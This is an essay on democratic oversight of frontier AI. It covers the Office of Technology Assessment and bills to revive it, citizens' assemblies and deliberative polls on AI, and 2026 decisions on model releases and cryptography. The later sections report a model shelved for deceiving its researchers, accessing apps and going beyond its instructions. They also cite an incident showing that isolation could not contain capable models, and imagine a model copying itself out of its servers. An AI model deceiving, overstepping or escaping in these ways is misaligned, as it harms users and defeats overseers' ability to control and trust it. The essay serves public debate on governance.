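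Critics also said the office duplicated the work of other bodies, such as the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO's staff were auditors and accountants, while the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' requests. Inouye seems to have been right, since Congress later spent years building up a technology assessment team at GAO.

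The complaint about public input is harder to answer. Richard Sclove, who campaigned for lay participation in technology assessment, said the office never developed a way to gather informed views from ordinary people. One former employee said it was "outrageous" to claim that citizens had been left out, but another described participation mainly by organised groups and admitted that it was sometimes unbalanced.

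### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut waste, and the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, was looking for an agency to eliminate. Graves and Schuman argue that he wanted Congress to cut its own budget first to justify deeper cuts elsewhere. Resentment over missile defence and suspicions of bias also played a part, but Graves and Schuman think the symbolism of Congress cutting its own budget mattered far more. A Heritage Foundation witness who wanted to abolish the office told Congress that it did "good work and useful work". A plan to move its work to the Congressional Research Service with a smaller budget nearly succeeded, but Congress stopped the office's funding in November 1995.

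The Federation of American Scientists blames a lack of demand, because too few members ever used the office. This fits with the other explanation, since Gingrich needed an agency that few members would fight for, and most members had little reason to care about an office that took requests only from committee chairs and its board. The office received more requests than it could accept, but they came from a small group.

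### The successors

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office by funding it. Instead, it gradually gave the work to GAO, which published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and early 2020. In 2019 GAO created a team for this work and for auditing federal science programmes. The team has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

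The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, would give GAO's team a firmer legal basis. It would authorise $13.4 million a year for the team and let any member of Congress ask for its help. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) proposes a congressional science adviser, whose office would answer members' questions and organise monthly briefings with input from technology industry leaders, who already have plenty of opportunities to brief Congress.

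On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced H.R. 10946, which would rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment as the Congressional Office of Technology. Mark Takano, the lead sponsor, said Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The Republican, Jay Obernolte, had co-written a draft law on frontier AI in June.

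The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, as Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. That is enough time to explain what a safety test measures or find a loophole in a draft law, but rarely enough to investigate something nobody has studied. The office would therefore need longer studies to draw on. In *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, the Federation of American Scientists expects the office to produce these studies as well as quick answers.

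Takano's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) was meant to correct the old design by letting any member request an assessment and get quick help without the board's review. To keep the office neutral, it would have required staff to carry out equal numbers of assessments for each party as far as possible. The bill had 11 sponsors, all Democrats, and never got out of committee.

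H.R. 10946 doesn't specify any funding. Takano last asked for $6 million, in *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano* (2024). That would pay for about 19 people at the OTA's cost per permanent employee. The OTA's final budget would be about $45 million in today's money, and Zach Graves estimates that an equivalent office would now cost nearly $100 million. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying last year, and Meta spent $26 million.

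The sponsors introduced the bill about two months before the end of Congress's term in early January, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by then. No further progress had been reported by early December.

### What the office would need for frontier AI

An office that relied only on published reports would have the same gaps in its knowledge as everyone else. The 1972 Act requires federal agencies to give the office information, and it lets the board demand documents and witnesses by majority vote. The wording of the board's power isn't limited to government, so it appears to cover AI companies. Takano's 2023 bill did not change that power. Neither of the biotechnology commission's drafts adds a power to demand documents from companies, and the proposed science adviser could demand information only from federal agencies.

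A subpoena is useful only if the office knows what to ask for. Issuing one also takes seven votes, so at least one member from each party would have to support it. For routine work, Congress could require companies to give the office the same evidence they give their embedded evaluators, including the parts they redact from public reports.

The staff couldn't check a company's tests from documents alone. The 1972 Act forbids the office to run laboratories or test facilities, which might rule out an in-house team that tests models. The office could hire outside evaluators instead, but they would need access to the company's models that didn't depend on its goodwill.

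Some evidence would have to stay secret. The Act lets the board withhold trade secrets and forbids the release of material protected by national security law. Members of Congress should still be able to see the evidence behind a secret conclusion, or they would have to rely on the office's word, much as the public now relies on METR's. In a public version, the staff could state which conclusions depend on the withheld evidence and how confident they are in them.

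Companies can pay AI specialists far more than Congress can. The new bill would let the office borrow scientists and engineers from industry or universities for up to a year. They would bring recent knowledge, but those who expect to return to an AI company would have a reason not to upset it. The office could keep them off any assessment that affects their employer and have permanent staff check their work. Germany kept its parliamentary technology assessment office, and this helped the country publish a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's release. Permanent staff who already know how the legislature works can begin a study without waiting for a new law or budget.

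### Whether choosing the options is a form of power

An office can influence a decision without recommending anything. Suppose 100 legislators are considering voluntary standards for AI, a licensing system and a moratorium.

| Legislators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Voluntary standards | Licensing | Moratorium |
| 35 | Moratorium | Licensing | Voluntary standards |
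| 25 | Licensing | Moratorium | Voluntary standards |

Licensing would beat voluntary standards by 60 votes to 40 and a moratorium by 65 to 35. But if the office's report leaves licensing out and nobody else proposes it, the moratorium beats voluntary standards by 60 to 40. The office has then changed the result, even though the legislators vote freely and every fact in the report may be correct.

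The staff also choose which effects to measure. In a report on AI and hospitals, they might count the hours that doctors save but not the patients who would rather talk to a person. They decide whose views to seek and what to assume will happen if Congress does nothing. Sclove argued that the old office sometimes gave the misleading impression that policy analysis can be objective, which hid the value judgments involved in framing a study. Readers can mistake a list of options for a neutral description more easily than a recommendation, which they can at least recognize as somebody's judgment.

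The power to draw up a list of options for legislators falls well short of epistocracy, because they can reject the whole list, add to it or ask someone else for advice. It becomes more worrying if they have no other source of advice and no time to question the report. The 2023 bill partly addressed this by having the office provide options for achieving goals that members had chosen. That works better for a definite goal, such as halving the time it takes to report a serious incident, than for a vague one, such as making AI "safe".

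Congress can't remove this power, but it can make it easier to see and correct. It could give members of either party the right to add an option before the staff begin their analysis. In the report, the staff could explain which options they rejected and why, and which values would favour each remaining option. For a model's release, those values might be Ruth's and Daniel's different views of how bad a catastrophe would be. The advisory panel could also publish its disagreements. It may still miss an option if all its members come from companies, universities and organised interest groups, which is a reason to ask ordinary citizens as well.

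## Asking citizens: consensus conferences and citizens' assemblies

Denmark also set up a body to advise its parliament on technology, the Danish Board of Technology. From 1987, the Board gave small groups of ordinary people time with the evidence and the experts, then asked the groups what they thought. The Office of Technology Assessment never found a way to do this. Other governments have since done it with hundreds of people at once, and a few have asked them about AI.

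An ordinary opinion poll can't replace a consensus conference or citizens' assembly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the question. A legislator can tell from these results that most people are uneasy, but not what they would give up for a slower pace.

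### How a Danish consensus conference works

A consensus conference is a small lay panel that questions experts in public and writes an agreed report on a technology. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, describes the method, which usually runs as follows:

1. The organisers recruit 14 to 16 people, taking account of their social and demographic backgrounds, and try to screen out applicants who are really experts on the subject.
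2. They appoint a planning committee of six to eight experts to keep the range of disciplines balanced. A writer, often a science journalist, prepares an introduction to the subject, and the committee approves it.
3. The panel meets for two preparatory weekends. Its members discuss the introduction, write their own questions and choose experts to answer them from a list the committee has drawn up.
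4. At the conference, the experts answer the questions in front of an audience, and the panel can press them on their answers.
5. The panel withdraws and writes a report that all its members can accept. The experts may correct factual mistakes but may not change the panel's opinions.
6. The organisers send the report to members of parliament, interest groups and the press.

Because the panel writes the questions, its members can ask about things the experts had not thought worth studying. The planning committee still has considerable influence, since it approves what the panel reads first and suggests whom the panel might hear from.

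The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Afterwards, the Danish parliament excluded research on genetically modified animals from its first biotechnology funding programme. That decision remains the best-known example of a conference affecting policy.

In March 1999 a Danish panel of 14 lay people considered genetically modified food. According to Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020), the members wanted very strict regulation rather than a ban. They also wanted more public money for research, so that the authorities would know as much as the manufacturers they regulated. The members had no training in genetics, but they recognized a problem that AI regulators also have. Participedia found no information on whether their advice changed any policy.

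In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) studied the conferences' influence by surveying and interviewing members of the Danish parliament and polling the public. He concluded that lay participation should supplement elected institutions' assessment of technology, not replace it, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate. A panel's report is not binding, so someone outside parliament has to keep asking what became of it.

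### How experts still shape the result

Blok studied a four-day conference in May 2003 on environmental economics, which puts money values on things like clean air so that governments can compare them with costs. The panel heard 19 experts, nine of them economists by training. Blok attended the conference, read the documents and interviewed the organiser, but nobody recorded the panel's private discussions. His account of who persuaded the panel therefore rests largely on the wording of its report.

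Denmark's government favoured this kind of analysis and had promised "more environment for money". The organisers wanted to avoid a simple for-or-against debate, so they asked about the analysis's strengths and weaknesses, and the introductory material assumed that its influence would grow. The panel accepted the analysis as a useful tool under certain conditions and added that "money isn't everything". Blok thinks the framing helps to explain this "yes but" answer. Similarly, a panel asked how companies should release powerful AI models safely is unlikely to answer that nobody should build them.

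The choice of experts also mattered. An environmental sociologist who knew the economists' survey methods argued that those methods treat people as consumers rather than citizens, and the panel repeated her point almost word for word in its report. She also suggested a discount rate of zero, which would count future harms as much as present ones. The economists then had to argue about the right rate in public, and the panel saw how much they disagreed.

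General appeals to the value of nature seem to have been easier to dismiss. Blok therefore wants panels to hear "hybrid" experts, who know a technical method well enough to show where it relies on value judgments. For an AI panel, that could be an evaluator who can explain why a company's survey classed any chance of danger below 50% as "unlikely".

The economists had many seats but did not get the outcome they wanted. According to the organiser, the panel lost some respect for them because they seemed unable to listen. The report also called for people from other disciplines to help design and check the economists' work. Parliament's environmental policy group never discussed the report, which the organiser considered unusual.

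### Larger assemblies in Ireland and France

A citizens' assembly usually has about 100 members or more, who vote on recommendations instead of having to agree. Organisers choose the members by lot and adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and region. This makes it harder for parties and lobbyists to pick the members, and it brings in people who would never stand for election.

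A larger random panel is more likely to include members of small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a panel of 15 has a 46% chance of including none of its members, compared with about 1 in 2,200 for an assembly of 150.

Ireland's assembly had 99 citizens and a judge as its chair. It spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 on abortion, which the constitution then prohibited in almost all cases. 87% of members voted against keeping the prohibition as it was, and 64% voted for abortion to be lawful for any reason, most of them with a time limit. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendations, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the prohibition, and later that year parliament legalised abortion up to 12 weeks of pregnancy.

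The assembly showed politicians, who had long avoided the subject, that ordinary people could discuss it calmly and would support a larger change than many expected. It doesn't deserve all the credit, since opinion had been shifting for years and only a referendum could change the constitution.

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had 150 members, who met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. The government asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially just way. They made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to submit them "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators, but he rejected three immediately, and the government weakened others. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at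 two and a half. The members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

In France, the government set the goal and the citizens chose the means. If the earlier arguments are right, citizens should help choose the goal for frontier AI, which is the level of risk to accept, while specialists work out how to meet it. Ireland is the closer precedent because its assembly had to decide what mattered and how much.

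### What deliberative polls have found about AI

A deliberative poll measures how people's opinions change when they learn more. Researchers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced reading material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Participants don't have to agree or write anything together. James Fishkin, who developed the method, directs the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has taken part in most of the deliberative polls on AI so far.

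Taiwan held a citizens' assembly on 23 March 2024 to ask how large online platforms should use AI against misinformation. The Ministry of Digital Affairs reports in *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* that the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. They chose participants to match the population in sex, age and region, and 447 people met online for one afternoon in 44 groups. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, had wanted an answer to fraudulent deepfake advertisements. Tang says that the software only assisted the discussions and that participants had to convince the other nine people in their group before an idea could go forward.

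The participants learned a little, averaging 4.0 correct answers on a quiz afterwards compared with 3.5 before. They also became more cautious about some rules. Support for making platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from 83% to 56%, and support for suspending AI systems that broke the standards fell from 90% to 84%. An ordinary poll would miss a shift like the one on disclosure, so a minister relying on one might pass a law that many people would doubt once they heard the arguments against it.

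Other results are harder to use. Afterwards, 85% agreed that platforms should have primary responsibility for protecting the integrity of information, and 86% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must therefore have agreed with both, although only one can have it. Participants rated each proposal separately from 0 to 10, so they didn't have to choose between the two.

The next month, the ministry discussed the results with large technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of letting a government centre test their models. The ministry also linked the results to a draft fraud law requiring advertisers to disclose deepfakes. But about 93% of participants had supported labels on AI-generated posts before any discussion, so an ordinary poll would have given the government the same support on that point.

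Taiwan compared participants' answers only with their own earlier ones. A control group of people who answer both surveys without deliberating makes changes in opinion easier to interpret. Suppose support for an AI law rises from 60% to 72% among participants and from 60% to 65% in the control group. News or chance could explain five points of the participants' rise, and deliberation probably explains the other seven.

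The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll that brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed Colorado's law on predictive algorithms, which companies and landlords may use to make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. Even a perfectly random sample of 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado group could reveal only large changes. The poll also doesn't show how well people could judge a small chance of catastrophe, because its subject was how to protect consumers from unfair decisions, which people know something about from their own lives.

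In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, systems that plan and act for their users. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were open to these riskier uses if the agents had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action.

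### Engaged California

California has tried a more open method. It invited every resident to answer questions about AI and work, and promised live discussions among a smaller group that would reflect the state's workforce, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). The questionnaire was open from 7 May to 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Engaged California's *What we heard* reports more than 2,700 participants, which is about one Californian in 14,000.

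The state published its findings on 13 October. Three themes had the most support: making AI companies answer for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) quotes one participant who wanted to make companies "open up their black box".

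The themes are a reasonable list of what worries people who chose to respond, but they don't show how strict the rules should be or what people would give up for them. The governor's office said the recommendations would help guide policy and add to a framework that already included the state's frontier AI law. That is a weak promise, because almost any later AI law could count as keeping it.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

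*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for giving randomly chosen citizens a part in governing AI. Landemore is the political theorist whose case for including everyone came up earlier. On 23 September 2026, after several AI company leaders had called for a slower pace, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and governments.

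They argue that companies and countries are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone helps, but each can catch a hare alone. The hunters would all rather share the stag, and each goes after a hare only if he fears that another hunter will. In their comparison, the stag is a pace of development slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

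Whether a company slows down can depend heavily on how much it trusts its rivals. Suppose it gains 10 points if every company slows down, nothing if it slows down while any other company races, and 6 if it races, whatever the others do. It should slow down only if the chance that all the others will do so is above 60%. With five rivals, each 90% likely to slow down independently, that chance is 59%, so the company races. If each rival is 95% likely to slow down, the chance rises to 77% and the company slows down.

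Landemore and Tang think this trust needs verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators inside the companies can check whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace. But the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival company has little reason to be reassured, and a rival government has even less. An assembly independent of all sides might be easier to believe.

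The argument depends on everyone preferring the shared slowdown to a lead. If a company would gain 12 points by racing while the others waited, more trust that they would wait would only make racing more attractive. President Trump seems to see the contest with China this way, since Hendrix quotes him saying "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly might still help through political pressure rather than reassurance, by showing leaders that their own citizens don't want such a race.

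An assembly also can't detect a hidden data centre, so it would depend on the same inspectors as everyone else. Its independence would be hard to secure, because somebody has to pay for it and run the draw that selects its members, and members from countries that punish dissent might be afraid to contradict their governments.

In August, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had described a way to begin. AI chatbots would first ask huge numbers of people what AI should do and never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions with each other. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would lead to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft. The result would not be legally binding but might gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of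 Human Rights has.

Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users may not represent humanity and that the models have values of their own. She cites an investigation by The Economist that found some models more secular or more individualist than any society. If such a model summarises what people said, it may omit views that differ from those values. The later stages are supposed to correct this, but the people in them will argue about what the first draft includes.

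The forum post *World Citizen Assembly about AI* raises the opposite worry, that a global assembly might come too early. It imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as urgent and climate change as a problem for later. Governments could have cited that verdict for decades. Setting a date for a second assembly would reduce this danger. The post also expects that safety would not come up in most AI assemblies unless the organisers raised it. This gives organisers an awkward choice, since putting catastrophe on the agenda may steer the members and leaving it off may hide it from them.

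### Which AI decisions suit an assembly

If a model copied itself out of a company's servers, finding out how this happened would take specialists, fast access to the company's systems and probably some secrecy. An assembly that meets one weekend a month couldn't do this.

Before the escape, a citizens' assembly could discuss how much risk of this kind society should accept and what officials may do in an emergency. For instance, it might let officials switch off a data centre for three days without a court order, but not if hospitals depend on it. Officials could then act quickly within limits that the public had considered calmly. Afterwards, another assembly could judge whether officials had kept to those limits. It should have different members, since people who wrote a rule may be too ready to believe that it worked.

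This division gives citizens the questions of value and specialists the urgent questions of fact, but Blok's study shows how it can go wrong. The 2003 panel put its technical questions in one block and its ethical ones in another, and mostly heard economists on the first and other experts on the second. This made the economists' methods look purely technical, although they contained many value judgments. An AI assembly that talks only about values would likewise never ask why an evaluator required 95% confidence instead of 99%. Its members should be able to question the people who run the tests, without needing to run them themselves.

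### Who accepts the invitation

Inviting people at random doesn't produce a random assembly, because most of them ignore the invitation. In Taiwan, fewer than one text message in 100 led to a valid reply. The final group matched the country in age, sex and region, but about 88% of its members had been to college or university.

Interest in the subject can also skew a group. If 30% of the public is very worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to accept an invitation, they will make up 46% of those who accept. Matching the group by age or region won't correct this. Organisers can ask invitees about AI, compare their answers with a good national survey and adjust the draw. Pay, childcare and help with technology also bring in people who would otherwise stay away.

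California's method is more exposed to this problem. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* explains that the discussion groups were drawn by lottery from people who had answered the questionnaire and said they were interested. This gave volunteers a fair chance of being chosen but left out everyone who hadn't volunteered.

Supporters can fairly reply that elections and public hearings also attract unrepresentative people, and that hearings often attract lobbyists. An assembly doesn't need a perfect sample to be an improvement. But if a government says that an assembly speaks for the public, it should be able to show that the members' views on AI resemble the public's.

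### Briefing, secrecy and speed

Whoever writes the briefing can influence everyone who reads it. All the members may repeat a mistake in the briefing, and the theorems on group judgment give no reason to expect a larger assembly to correct it. Asking outsiders to check the briefing helps. For the 2025 poll on AI agents, academics and groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the material for balance. A stronger safeguard is to let opposing sides each write part of the briefing, and to let members call experts who aren't on the organisers' list.

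Some of the evidence about frontier AI has to stay secret, but an assembly can often manage without it by making conditional decisions. Members don't need to know how a model helps someone make a weapon to decide what chance of an attack they would accept in return for which benefits. Evaluators with full access can then report whether a model exceeds that limit. The members still have to trust those evaluators, so it would help if a few people they chose could see the secret evidence and check that the public summary is fair.

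Assemblies are slow. France's took nearly nine months, long enough for AI models to improve a great deal. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues that this slowness can be an advantage, because deliberation may "slow things down just enough" for decisions to be legitimate and take safety into account. That works only if companies wait for the result, and so far nothing obliges them to.

A better reply is that some conclusions go out of date faster than others. A judgment about a particular model may be useless within months. The risk of mass death that people will accept in exchange for cheaper medicine probably changes more slowly, so an assembly can settle on a level before anyone knows which model it will apply to. A standing assembly with rotating members could also meet at short notice. Paris already has one, which is among the cases in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's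 *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

### When an AI company pays

Companies have backed several of the largest exercises on AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum on chatbots, supported by Meta, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A 2025 forum on AI agents involved Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash.

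Stanford's researchers analysed the results of the chatbot forum themselves, in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), which makes it harder for a sponsor to hide an unwelcome answer but doesn't stop sponsors from influencing the question. The 2025 forum asked how companies should develop and deploy agents, but the companies still decided whether and when to do so. Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. A sponsor learns and proves more when the public asks for something the sponsor had not planned to do.

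Landemore accepts money from AI companies because she thinks only they can reach enough people quickly. She points out that Anthropic helped about 1,000 Americans write principles for a model in 2023, and that the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. But when Anthropic wrote a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it relied on a small internal team, some outside experts and the model itself. Landemore also advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that funded ten teams to test ways of gathering public input, and says the programme never came close to the scale that the company's reach could support.

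These examples suggest that companies find public input interesting but don't consider themselves bound by it. They could pay into a fund that an independent body controls, much as some regulators charge the industries they supervise. A company could also promise in advance either to follow certain recommendations or to explain publicly why it won't.

### The people outside the room

Lafont thinks an assembly can fail democracy even if it is well run. In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, she observes that an assembly resembles the public when it first meets, but deliberation is meant to change its members' minds. By the end, they may no longer think as the public does.

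An assembly might begin with 40% of its members supporting a ban on some kind of AI model, the same share as in the public, and end with 65%. If its decision becomes law, the 60% of the public who oppose the ban have to obey an assembly that no longer shares their view. An opponent outside the assembly can't assume that taking part would have changed her mind, since 35% of the members still didn't support the ban at the end. She also can't vote the members out, as she could a legislator.

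Landemore is more willing to let assemblies make decisions, because everybody has an equal chance of being picked. This is a real form of equality, but a small one, because the chance is so low. If an assembly of 150 met every year in a country of 50 million adults, a person would have roughly a 1 in 6,000 chance of being picked at any point in 55 years. People who were never picked would still need a reason to accept the assembly's decisions.

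Ireland avoided most of the problem by letting all voters make the final decision. The assembly's reasons were public, people could argue about them for a year, and voters reached a similar conclusion in the referendum. Voters can also hold a legislature responsible if it debates and votes on an assembly's proposals. Lafont herself sees a use for assemblies in this advisory role, for example to challenge a majority or warn the public about an issue it has neglected.

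Another remedy is to let many more people deliberate. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin asks whether automated moderation could spread deliberation widely enough to make whole elections more deliberative, and draws on a large experiment that followed its participants until the US midterm elections a year later. If most voters had a few hours of good discussion before an AI referendum, they would have less need to defer to anybody. But whoever ran the moderating software would have some influence over all of them.

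### Designing an assembly on AI risk

Austin (2026) says in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. An assembly can be representative if it selects its members carefully by lot, and transparent if it holds public hearings, but to be accountable it needs a connection to people whom voters can remove.

A legislature could ask 150 people what risk of a mass-casualty accident from frontier AI the country should tolerate, and in return for what. An independent commission would choose them by lottery so that they matched the public in age, education and views on AI. Supporters of faster and slower development would each write part of the briefing. Members would see each risk worded in several ways and hear what could be lost through delay. They could add options, call their own experts and publish a minority report. The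 legislature would have to vote on the proposals within, say, six months, and ministers would have to give written reasons for rejecting any of them.

Such an assembly might well fail to agree on a number. Ruth and Daniel could spend five weekends together and still disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. But legislators would learn how the members split, which arguments changed their minds and which limits almost nobody would accept.

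Several signs suggest that an exercise is only for show:

- The question leaves out the option that the sponsor would like least, such as not building the system at all.
- The sponsor alone chooses the experts, and participants can't ask for others.
- The organisers describe a group of volunteers as "the public".
- Participants rate a list of attractive proposals but never have to choose between them.
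- The report gives broad themes without votes, disagreements or minority views.
- AI software summarises what people said, and they have no chance to correct it.
- Nobody with power has promised to respond by a certain date.
- Every recommendation matches something the sponsor was already doing.

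## Three decisions of 2026 worked through

Companies and officials made three large decisions about frontier AI in the second half of 2026 without waiting for a citizens' assembly or a vote in Congress. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had tried to deceive its researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography and kept their methods secret. The heads of several leading companies agreed that AI development needed to slow down, but each company continued to set its own pace.

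### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, had concluded that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company required stronger safeguards for the release.

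OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. It was expected to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

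The factual questions are how often the model deceives people or oversteps, whether it would do so as often in real use, and how much of this safeguards would catch. The value question is how much deception and overstepping people should accept for the sake of a better model. If the model deceived its user in 1 task out of 10,000, and customers gave it 50 million tasks a day, it would deceive users 5,000 times a day. If nearly all of these deceptions were false claims to have finished work, many customters might accept them. But if the model could break into computers as well as GPT-6 Astra can, a handful of the 5,000 could do serious damage. Engineers can count the deceptions, but their training doesn't equip them to say how many are tolerable. OpenAI's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't show where the company had set the bar.

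Outsiders have good reason to believe the test results, because OpenAI reported finding a danger and gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks.

OpenAI announced this as its own decision. It had the expertise to run the tests, but no public body had authorised it to decide how much deception the public should accept. The lack of authorisation matters much more when a company releases a product that puts other people at risk than when it withholds one, which it needs nobody's permission to do. OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, and then GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The shelving is evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up sales for safety, but it doesn't show that the company's safety standard is the one the public would choose.

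Withholding a model from customers also doesn't settle how the company uses it internally. In July, a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

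The US government may have more say over AI releases than the public knew. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, examines unreleased models and occasionally slows their release. VandeHei says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he doesn't name them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he thinks the government's approach is smart. Officials who answer to an elected president have a better claim to this power than a company does, but voters who don't know about the power can't judge how officials use it.

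Delegation suits decisions about releases. A legislature would decide how much risk a release may add, and a regulator would see the test results before release and have perhaps 30 days to object. Companies could still choose to hold models back themselves. A month's delay is usually acceptable, but an assembly would take far longer to consider each model. OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo a break-in the model has already carried out.

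This arrangement could punish honesty. If OpenAI tests a model thoroughly and reports deception, the regulator blocks the model. A rival that tests carelessly finds nothing and gets approval, so companies learn to test less thoroughly. The regulator could reduce this problem by sending outside evaluators to run the same tests on every company's models, but the evaluators might still miss things that the people who trained the model would have noticed.

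### The cryptography disclosure

Cryptography protects payments and messages with mathematical problems that take too long to solve in practice. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the weaknesses didn't affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

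*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how confusingly the news reached the public. On 2 December the NSA called for the switch to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged.

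The companies had been talking privately to the government since the summer. VandeHei writes that they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. Anthropic has been on hold since October, and Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. OpenAI paused too.

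Reuters also learned that the NSA is considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would limit what their customers' models could do. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

Several questions of fact bear on the secrecy and the pause:

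- How soon could anyone use the weaknesses in a real attack?
- When would other researchers find them?
- How quickly can banks, hospitals and governments replace their systems?
- Does a pause at three American companies slow anybody else down?

Other questions would remain even if everyone knew those answers:

- Who should learn of a weakness first, and for how long may they keep it to themselves?
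- How much danger may officials impose on organisations that are slow to change, in order to keep a method from attackers?
- May a government use a weakness for spying before everyone has fixed it?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the caution about disclosure but not the pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and supports giving people time to fix systems before researchers publish a threat to them. She objects to slowing research because people trust a cryptographic system when many skilled researchers have tried and failed to break it, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells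 encryption products, but readers can judge her argument without relying on her word.

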